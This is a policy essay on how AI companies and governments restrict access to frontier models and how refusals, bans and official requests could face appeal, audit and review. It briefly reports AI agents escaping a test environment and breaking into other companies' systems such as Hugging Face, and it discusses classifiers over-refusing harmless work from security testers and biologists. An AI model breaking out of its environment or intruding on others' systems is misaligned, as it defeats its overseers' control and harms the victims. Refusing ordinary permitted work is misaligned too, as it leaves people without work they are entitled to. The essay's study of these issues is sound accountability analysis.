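The act was designed for services such as social networks and doesn't fit AI chatbots well. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the act and others as outside it. A feature that publishes a user's work or lets her share a conversation through a public link looks most like hosting. When a classifier blocks an answer in a private chat, the company is withholding the model's text rather than removing something the user posted, so the duty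 to give reasons probably doesn't apply.

The tester has a stronger case under the act if a company closes her account because of files or messages she stored there. The company can then plausibly be treated as a host that has suspended a user because of her content. The act helps her much less if OpenAI rejects her application for Daybreak, because OpenAI hasn't removed anything or suspended an existing service.

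### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may apply when someone is refused access. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

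Companies sometimes divide a decision so that none of them seems to have made it automatically. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts, and a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA said it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

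The same reasoning could apply to Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic. If a provider nearly always follows Persona's automated result, Persona may count as making the decision. The reasoning also means that a provider can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. But Article 22 doesn't apply if a person at OpenAI genuinely weighs the tester's application, even if that person makes a poor decision.

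She would also have to show a significant effect. One blocked request probably wouldn't have one, since she could rephrase it or use another model. Losing access to the tools she needs for her work might. OpenAI's support staff can't override a rejection, so if the rejection were an automated decision under Article 22, the company would have to put her in touch with someone who could.

In another ruling, in February 2025, the EU's highest court clarified what explanation people can demand. A phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not have been enough. If the company believed an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator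 or court, which would decide how much she could see. An AI company could protect the details of its safeguards in the same way and still give some explanation for a refusal. But Article 22 protects only individuals, so an organisation refused Red access can't use it.

### Does the AI Act ban predicting misuse?

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or a personality assessment. The ban reflects something close to Floud and Young's presumption of harmlessness, because it prevents people from treating someone as a likely criminal merely for resembling others. It allows AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

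The ban isn't limited to the police, and many kinds of AI misuse are crimes, so it might cover AI companies that score their users. Under the European Commission's guidance, which isn't binding, private companies can fall within the ban when they act for law enforcement or when the law requires them to assess the risk of particular crimes. The guidance excludes companies that profile customers in the ordinary course of business to protect their own interests, if predicting crime is only incidental. That exclusion may not cover a company that scores users specifically to find future hackers, because predicting crime is less incidental to that work than to a shop's checks for bad debts.

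Most safety classifiers would fall outside the ban anyway, because they respond to what a user has typed. A system that flagged the tester as a likely criminal only because of her nationality, age and lack of an employer would be much closer to what the act forbids. If the EU ever required AI providers to screen their customers for criminal risk, as banks must screen for money laundering, the ban would be more likely to apply under the Commission's reading. Providers' software could then label a customer a likely criminal only if they had evidence about what she had done.

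## Do appeals against refusals and bans work?

A company can offer an appeal even where no law requires one. Anthropic lets people appeal account bans and publishes counts of appeals and reversals every six months. It reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for July to December 2025, and 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

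### Two years of bans at Anthropic

The last two columns of this table follow from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
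| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and appeals rose nearly as fast. Overturned bans rose about 25-fold, so the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. It had been about 4% in late 2024, the earliest period for which Anthropic (2025) gave figures.

Anthropic did not explain either increase when it published the new figures. It may have had many more users, or caught many more accounts that people had registered in bulk. But the appeal rate stayed at about 3.5%, and it should have fallen sharply if bulk registration were the main cause, because hardly anyone would bother to appeal a ban on a throwaway account.

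A change in what Anthropic counts doesn't seem to explain the jump either. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only bans for breaking its usage policy. By January 2026 it had added breaches of its terms of service and of its rule on supported regions, but that wider description already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025.

The success rate could have risen because Anthropic was making more mistakes, because its reviewers became more willing to admit them, or because the mix of appeals changed. To use invented figures, suppose reviewers overturn 3% of the misuse bans that users appeal and 20% of the location bans, because it is easier to prove where you live than what you intended. If location cases grew from almost none to 45% of appeals, the overall success rate would rise from 3% to about 11%, even if Anthropic judged each kind of case as before.

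Anthropic also doesn't report how many appeals were still pending at the end of June. If a quarter were, the success rate among decided appeals would be about 14%.

These figures don't show how many of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 mistakes, or about 0.4% of bans. If the people who didn't appeal had equally good cases, there were about 1.2 million. The true number could be higher still, because reviewers can uphold wrongful bans. A reviewer who can't see the freelance security tester's contract with a client, for example, may repeat the classifier's error and treat her as a criminal. Reviewers may also wrongly reverse some bans and let dishonest users back in.

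The figures also leave out many people affected by predictions of misuse. The table covers only bans, so it omits people whose requests are blocked by a classifier or whose applications to OpenAI's Daybreak programme are rejected.

Social networks and other online platforms reverse more of their decisions than Anthropic does. Since the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply, they have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission. Those decisions include deleting or hiding posts as well as suspending accounts, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate. Comparing Anthropic fairly with OpenAI or Google would require figures split by the reason for each ban, because a company that excludes more countries will ban more people for their location.

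### What a banned or refused user can do

To appeal a ban, a user has to log in to Claude with the banned account and fill in a form, according to Anthropic. The company's Safeguards team can then investigate the reason for the ban. If Anthropic has paused an organisation because of unusual activity, a member in good standing can click a button to request a review. Someone who thinks a warning was a mistake has to email the company. For business customers using the API, warnings depend on violations across the entire account, so one employee's requests count against everyone who shares it.

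The appeal form is simple, but users may have to guess what to write on it. In its instructions, Anthropic lists repeated misuse, an unsupported location and breaches of its terms as possible grounds for a ban, but doesn't promise to tell users which one applied. It also gives no deadline for its reply and warns that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch. A freelancer who loses her account halfway through a job may lose the client before anyone reads her appeal.

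The Safeguards team also designs the detection systems that lead to bans. Its staff are well placed to spot a technical error, but they have less reason to doubt a system they built.

How much OpenAI tells someone without Daybreak access depends on why she lacks it. If she loses access because her security settings or subscription no longer qualify, a notice identifies the requirement, and she can fix the problem and reapply. If she fails verification, she can try again only when the system offers her another attempt. A retry is a weak substitute for an appeal because nobody has to consider whether the first result was wrong.

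People whom OpenAI has already approved have a better way to appeal. They can report a clearly defensive request that the safeguards blocked, describe the task and confirm that they had permission to test the system. The same information could help show that a tester who failed verification is honest, but OpenAI's support staff can't use it to reverse that result.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies that hear disputes under the Digital Services Act, received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, according to Courthouse News. But according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to hand over the content it needs to judge whether the suspension was justified.

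AI companies could run into the same problem for a better reason. Anthropic keeps business traffic for 30 days, and an appeal can easily take longer, so the company would need to keep the disputed material until the appeal was over.

### When the complaint is about the rule

An appeal works best when a company has its facts wrong. Suppose Anthropic bans the tester because it thinks she opened her account in a country it doesn't serve. If she was somewhere else, she can say so on the appeal form. If she was there, the ban is correct under the rule, and arguing that the rule is unfair won't get her account back.

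OpenAI has similar rules for Daybreak. It tells people outside the supported regions that it can't approve them, and it rejects two models of hardware security key, whoever owns them. An applicant refused under these rules could prove that she is honest and still not get access.

Appealing against a classifier's decision would often be just as useless. If the tester's request falls in Fable 5's safety margin, Anthropic may already agree that it was harmless, so she would have to show that the margin is too wide. She would need evidence about thousands of other people's requests, which only Anthropic has.

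Companies do change their rules, but the best-known changes at Anthropic didn't come from appeals. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company agreed to make Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible after a public outcry. Anthropic also narrowed the biology filter after consulting experts, and both changes helped people who had never complained.

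Public pressure works better for prominent people, though. The critics of the hidden safeguard were well known enough to embarrass Anthropic in an afternoon. Freelancers who want OpenAI to open its Red tier to individuals would find it much harder to get attention, even with an equally good case.

### The UN Ombudsperson

The United Nations has a much more developed system for people governments consider dangerous. The Security Council keeps a list of people and groups it associates with al-Qaeda and ISIL (Islamic State). Governments must freeze their assets and restrict their travel. A committee of the Council's members controls the list, and since 2009 an independent Ombudsperson has had the job of reviewing requests to be taken off it.

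The Ombudsperson can't remove anyone from the sanctions list. According to the United Nations, he collects information from governments, hears from the applicant, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. The committee can overturn that recommendation in some circumstances, but as of 2024 it had never done so.

The UN Ombudsperson's access to evidence depends on governments. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), his office had 22 standing arrangements for seeing classified information, but in the two cases completed in the previous six months, seven governments never replied to him. He also travels to interview applicants, because he considers meeting them in person critical to judging their credibility. Since June 2024, applicants have been entitled to see his report on their case, with only security-sensitive passages removed,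 whether they win or lose.

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list now, so a person can win even if the listing was once justified. He isn't bound by a national court's conclusions, and he doesn't rule on whether the committee was right to list the person originally. AI companies could use this approach for old bans, since a user who broke a rule as a teenager may be harmless five years later. But an innocent person would get no finding that the original decision was a mistake.

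By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 requests after a full review and granted 71 of them, or 70%. United Nations (2021) recorded 65 successes in the first 88 cases, so only six of the next 14 succeeded. Perhaps the success rate fell because the people with the strongest cases applied first.

The 70% success rate for appeals against the UN list doesn't show that the list is less accurate than Anthropic's bans, because very different people appeal. The Ombudsperson's office had accepted only 111 requests since it began, and lawyers helped with 64 of them. The office received no new requests in the six months before the 2024 report. The Ombudsperson suspected that many people on the list didn't know they could apply, which would limit how many mistakes even a fair procedure could correct.

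It is also slow. One successful request took 14 months, from June 2023 to August 2024. That would be too long for the tester, because the model she wanted would be out of date by then. The office lacks full control over its administration, which the Ombudsperson sees as a threat to its independence. A UN cash shortage has also made it harder to arrange interviews.

### What a credible second look requires

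Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that when a decision made or supported by an AI system has serious consequences, the people affected need an easy way to object, a prompt review by a body they recognise as impartial, and a remedy that corrects the mistake. A company could set up an internal appeals unit separate from the staff who made the decision, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. It should publish short deadlines, and silence should not count as a refusal. The reviewers need guaranteed access to the evidence, including information about the AI system where the decision depends on it.

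The table compares three systems with these requirements. The two company columns are based on the instructions OpenAI and Anthropic give their users.

| Requirement | Anthropic's ban appeals | Failed Daybreak verification | UN Ombudsperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy way to object | Online form | Another attempt, if the system offers one | Request to the Ombudsperson, but few people apply |
| Impartial reviewer | Safeguards team, which also designs the detection systems | None | Separate office without full autonomy |
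| Published deadlines | None | None | Yes, but recent cases took over a year |
| Reasons | Not promised | Support can't explain the checks | Nearly all of the report |
| Access to evidence | Company's own records | No reviewer to see it | Depends on governments |
| Remedy | Account restored | None through support | Removal from the list, if the committee agrees |

Anthropic could meet several more of these requirements fairly easily by telling each user which rule she broke, setting a deadline and having a separate team handle appeals. OpenAI would have to make a larger change, because it would first need to give someone the power to reverse a decision to refuse an applicant.

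Reviewing appeals carefully would be expensive, but probably not prohibitively so. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 66,000 hours over six months, the work of roughly 70 full-time reviewers, which a large AI company can afford. Such a company couldn't interview every banned user as the Ombudsperson interviews applicants, but it could reserve longer reviews for people who need access for their work.

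Abiri also wants companies to learn from appeals, keep a public register of appeals, outcomes and the resulting rule changes, and let people petition to change the rules. Anthropic's totals are a start, but outsiders can't tell from them which rules produce the most mistakes. A petition would suit the tester's complaint about Red better than an appeal, because she wouldn't have to find an error in her own case before arguing that OpenAI should accept individuals. OpenAI would have to answer her main points but could still refuse.

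A system could have all these features and still be unfair. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully, and people can believe that when it isn't true. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that orderly legal rules made people in China see even online censorship as more legitimate, although the rules came without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Abiri warns against appeals that are only for show.

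To check whether its appeals correct mistakes, a company could ask outside reviewers to examine a random sample of its bans, including ones nobody appealed. If 5% of a sample of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were wrong, that would suggest about 570,000 mistakes, more than 13 times the number of bans it overturned.

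## How could those who restrict access be held to account?

Checking a random sample of Anthropic's bans would show how often the company misapplies its rules, but not whether officials had privately asked for a rule. When the Commerce Department cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it at least sent a letter, which a customer could challenge in court. An informal request may leave nothing to challenge. The company that agrees to it has little reason to sue, and the people who lose access may never find out about the request.

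### Restriction by request

Less than two weeks after that letter, the White House asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, which advise on policy and don't license products.

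OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that it gave around 20 companies a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the administration approved customers case by case and that its criteria were unclear. The freelance security tester had no published conditions to meet.

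OpenAI's safety policy did not require the delay. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 found the beginnings of an exploit but didn't produce a working one. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI therefore placed it below the policy's "Cyber Critical" threshold. Officials may reasonably have wanted a lower threshold, since a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product. But the framework for such decisions, which President Trump had ordered on 2 June, didn't exist yet.

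The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the model while OpenAI's specialists stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration then lifted the limits, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported, so most customers waited 13 days. The wait was short, officials used it for testing, and the request did much less damage than the order against Anthropic. However, no published rule limited the delay to 13 days or required anyone to explain it.

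Another set of requests concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and messages private. These requests lasted longer and stayed secret for months. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some widely used encryption was weaker than people had thought. Both companies told the government and later described the findings in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

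*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research because the National Security Agency (NSA) asked them to. Its anonymous sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had practically stopped in November. VandeHei (2026) also reports the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

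The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. It says the companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. They are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A university cryptographer who attacks encryption schemes to check whether they are safe may therefore face the same refusals as the tester.

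Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of this. She supports delaying disclosure while people assess a weakness and protect their systems (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she objects to slowing the research itself, because cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and a third could probably do the same, which supports her objection.

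The NSA's best reply is that no one can steal a method from a company that hasn't discovered it. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work. That risk may justify a pause of a few weeks while the companies improve their security, but it is a poor reason for an indefinite pause, which would keep defenders from learning which other systems are weak.

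The NSA is also considering wider limits, which Reuters' sources said could include government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work and a first look for the agency at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether the limits would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, outsiders can't check which models officials have kept from the public or why.

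### The June order, two bills and Amodei's proposal

Trump's executive order of 2 June was supposed to make this process more regular by directing federal agencies to create a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. A White House official said the framework was finished by the 1 August deadline, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Five days later, the framework's text was still not public.

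Even descriptions of the order differ. The Stimson Center says the order created a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic, which promised to take part, describes it as a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A single body could do both, but screening models before release is a very different power from handling software vulnerabilities.

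Two bills in Congress would put some duties into law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would regulate how companies manage catastrophic risks. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their models. Lieu's office argues for such measures after incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' systems during tests, so the main worry is losing control of a model rather than customer misuse.

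Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in a June essay, quoted by Rozenshtein, that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" when a third-party assessment finds "unacceptable risks". AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

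| Measure | What it requires | Who decides | Standard | Review of decisions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | A framework for reviewing frontier models before release | Several federal agencies | Not public in August | Not public in August | Framework complete, according to the White House |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk-management plans, continuing assessments, audits, incident reports, and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits | Not given in Lieu's summary | Duties depend on the developer's size | Not given in Lieu's summary | Introduced in the House; not law as of August |
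| AI Kill Switch Act | The technical means to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models | Not given in Lieu's summary | An imminent or catastrophic-risk event | Not given in Lieu's summary | Introduced in the House; not law as of August |
| Amodei's proposal | Assessments, audits, a pause, and a government power to block | The government, after an outside assessment | "Unacceptable risks" | Protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | A proposal |

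The FRONTIER Act would mostly hold developers accountable for the dangers of their models. That could indirectly help people who are refused access, because audits might show that a danger is smaller than a company believed. But the duties that Lieu's office lists don't include giving those people reasons or an appeal.

In June, Anthropic turned off both models within about five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, so requiring a kill switch wouldn't have helped. Anthropic lacked a quick way to turn off only the dangerous part. Requiring developers to be able to slow or limit a model could help with that, but it would also make shutdowns easier to order, so Congress would need to specify who may order one, on what evidence and for how long.

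The most useful feature of Amodei's proposal is that an outside body would assess the danger before the government acted on it. In June, officials judged the danger and imposed the restriction themselves, without publishing any evidence. An outside assessment would make it harder for a government to invent or exaggerate a danger to punish a company. It would help much less if the government could choose a sympathetic assessor, or if "unacceptable" had no definition. A government could also show favouritism by assessing some companies' models and ignoring similar ones from other companies, so whether a model must be assessed should depend on its abilities, not on who made it.

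### Publishing the criteria

Clear criteria would have prevented some of the confusion over GPT-5.6, because a company outside the first 20 could have checked whether it qualified. A written rule on whether additions needed approval might also have prevented the dispute over the partners that Anthropic added to the government's approved list for Mythos.

Publishing criteria isn't enough if they are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These policies describe how a company will decide that a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about decisions as serious as pausing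 development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

The study scored companies' written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. It also compared a young industry with the standards of much older ones. But a company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't simply due to AI being new.

California requires large developers to publish these policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, as Stelling and colleagues note. The threat of fines encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make vague ones that are harder to break, so a law needs to set a minimum level of detail. An applicant to a tier like Daybreak Red should be able to read the rules and predict with reasonable confidence whether they will get access. Companies should also date and explain each change to their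 policies, since Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The June dispute was partly about how serious one jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since started drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four factors:

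- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's evidence, the results Amazon obtained would score close to zero for capability gain, because weaker models could produce them too. Officials may have been more worried about breadth, since the technique might also have worked on more dangerous requests. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have known which tests to run. The scale could also have shown that Fable 5 was being singled out, because a weaker model that gave the same results should have received the same attention.

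The June proposal doesn't include a formula for combining the four scores, and the choice of formula matters. Suppose each factor is scored from 0 to 3, and a well-known jailbreak works on everything with a single prompt but gives attackers nothing new. Adding its scores gives 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 out of 12, which looks alarming. Multiplying them gives zero, which is more sensible. But multiplying would also give zero to a technique that enables a devastating attack and is known to only one expert, who might work for a hostile government. It would be better to ask first whether the jailbreak adds a dangerous capability, then use the other factors to decide how fast to respond.

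Someone independent also has to score jailbreaks. Anthropic sells the model in question, and Amazon, whose report led to the June order, is a major investor in Anthropic, so neither is independent. Government testers could do the scoring if they published the result and let the company reply once it had fixed the flaw. Even then, the score wouldn't be enough to judge a restriction, because it doesn't measure what users lose.

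### Making restrictions expire

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic applied "until further notice", and the pause in cryptography research has no published end date. If a restriction has an expiry date, it ends unless officials give a reason to continue it, so the company or its customers don't have to persuade officials to lift it.

How long a restriction should last depends on what people need the time for. A few days is enough to compare a jailbreak with what weaker models can do. In cryptography, people need time to move their systems to post-quantum methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and don't have the newly found weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. A restriction on publishing the weaknesses could last until the most important systems elsewhere have moved too, and be reviewed at fixed dates. Some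 risk would remain after that, because attackers can later decode encrypted messages they have already recorded.

Renewal can become routine, though. Britain's Parliament had to renew the power to make control orders every year, and it did so until the government replaced them. An expiry date is more useful if renewal requires new evidence and a decision by someone other than the official who imposed the restriction.

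It also needs a starting date, which an informal request may not have. Any official who asks a company to withhold a model or stop a line of research should therefore have to put the request in writing, with a reason and an end date. Officials could still evade the rule by telephoning instead. To make that harder, the law could also require companies to record such requests, so that someone could compare the two sets of records.

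### A reviewer who can see secrets

Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation could be a model for someone who oversees restrictions on AI access. The reviewer, usually a senior barrister from outside government, has the security clearance to read secret files and can question officials. The reviewer reports on how the laws work in practice, and ministers must put the reports before Parliament.

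The reviewer can't cancel an order, and can change the rules only by persuading ministers and Parliament. In 2014 David Anderson, then the reviewer, recommended a higher standard of proof for the measures that had replaced control orders. Ministers would have to be satisfied that someone had probably been involved in terrorism, instead of reasonably believing it. Parliament made that change in 2015. It returned to reasonable belief in 2021, even though a later reviewer, Jonathan Hall, had doubted that the government needed more power.

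An American reviewer for AI could receive every government request to delay, limit or withdraw a model, including requests that companies accepted voluntarily. The reviewer could publish how many there were, how long they lasted and how often later tests supported them. This would have prevented officials from rejecting several models without anyone independent knowing. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious AI incidents, and Congress could require the same notice when an agency stops a model.

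To be effective, the reviewer would need technical staff as well as clearance. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models thoroughly, so a reviewer without technical staff would have to rely on the agency under review.

A company under investigation can limit what outside reviewers examine and publish. After OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigators could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Reviewers should have a legal right to choose the questions, test the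 model and publish their conclusions, with deletions allowed only for reasons listed in law.

### Counting who gets refused

A restriction can follow its published criteria and still fall mostly on one group. To find out, an auditor can compare how often a provider refuses harmless requests from two groups, such as freelancers and employees of large companies:

Refusal gap = share of group A's harmless requests refused − share of group B's harmless requests refused

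The comparison should cover only harmless requests, because any sensible filter will refuse security testers more often than poets. Suppose a provider refuses 15% of harmless requests from freelancers and 10% from employees. An auditor would need about 2,100 harmless requests from each group to estimate that five-point gap to within two points with 95% confidence. An outsider could send that many, but the provider might well ban the account for probing its safeguards, so auditors would need some legal protection.

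Auditors wouldn't necessarily need to see inside the model. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that treated two groups differently to varying degrees, then tested how well an automated auditor could estimate each difference. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the classifiers' internal workings. Internal access was decisive in another experiment, where the auditor had to detect when a developer had substituted the response to a different input. An auditor who suspects that a company treats test accounts unusually well may therefore need to look inside. The study's classifiers were much simpler than the ones on Fable 5, so the results are only a rough guide.

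Auditors can't use test requests to check whether OpenAI treats Daybreak applicants fairly, because they can't create hundreds of applicants with genuine passports. OpenAI would have to let them see its decisions, broken down by country, employment and reason for refusal. Auditors should mostly use the information applicants already supply, because collecting sensitive details just for an audit would create a new privacy risk. Such an audit could have shown OpenAI how many qualified freelancers it excludes by reserving Red for businesses. A similar audit of Anthropic's biology filter might have revealed differences between groups before the August revision, such as how much more often the filter interrupted biologists than other scientists.

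### Licences, requests or resilience

People who want a statute think officials will control powerful models anyway, so that control should at least follow rules. Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless" and argued that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. Anthropic wants rules that are "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. Abiri adds that court-like procedures can make a private company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify its power to make them. Meta adopted such procedures when it set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about posts.

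The White House adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford audits that might ruin a small competitor. Requirements that increase with a developer's size, as in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce this problem. Anthropic's interest does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason not to let the company write the details.

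A statute doesn't appear close to passing. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in early December. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside his company.

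This delay is the main argument for accepting informal control as a first step. Officials can make a request in a day and withdraw it once they are satisfied with the test results, whereas a bad law may last for decades. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to take charge of code-breaking research, though he called encryption "a little bit of special case". VandeHei, despite his remark about a secret regime, considers the companies' cooperation with the government smart and proactive.

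Informal control is easiest to defend in an emergency. It becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, because officials who can already get what they want by asking have less reason to support a law that would limit them. The companies also know how the current arrangement works and may come to prefer it to an open one, where customers and competitors could object.

A third group doubts that restricting access deserves so much effort. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from misuse. They prefer this to trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think such limits are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave everyone exposed when a single barrier fails. Defences can often work better elsewhere.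 For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or a scam, but an email provider can check the sender and the link. The Stimson Center adds that open models let many outsiders look for faults, and that cutting off foreign users encourages other countries to buy AI from China.

This policy of resilience would remove much of the accountability problem, since nobody has to justify refusing access to a model that anyone can download. It works best where people can repair the damage or block the attack at a later stage. The lasting repair for a weakness in widely used cryptography is to replace the cryptography, which takes months or years. Until then, someone has to decide who may know about the weakness and answer for keeping it secret from others. Goldwasser, who opposes slowing research, accepts that this requires caution.

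### Can officials keep secrets and still face review?

The cryptography pause is a good test of accountability because publishing the evidence could help attackers. The mathematics should go only to people who need it to repair systems or check the government's claims. But the government could publish in advance its standard for imposing a pause, the legal basis and the maximum length without revealing any weakness.

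It is harder to decide whether the existence of a pause should be secret. If the NSA announced that it had stopped research on one kind of encryption, rival governments would know where to look. When the agency and the companies warned in December that some cryptography was weaker than people had believed, the price of bitcoin fell sharply, but Google and Mozilla also sped up their moves to safer methods. Officials could tell a cleared reviewer and the relevant committees of Congress at once, and the public after a fixed delay. The delay should be short if customers are losing access, because they need to make other plans.

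Secrecy is also less of an obstacle here than in the no-fly cases, where travellers often couldn't tell what allegations they had to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered the weaknesses themselves, so a judge or reviewer could hear them and the NSA argue the matter in full at a closed hearing, and the companies would learn little they didn't already know.

Review only works if someone argues against the restriction. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may not contest a request, and its customers can't contest one they don't know about. The law could require the reviewer to appoint someone with security clearance to argue against any pause that lasts longer than, say, 30 days. That person should be free to consult cryptographers who work for neither the companies nor the NSA, since both may have reasons to keep the arrangement going.
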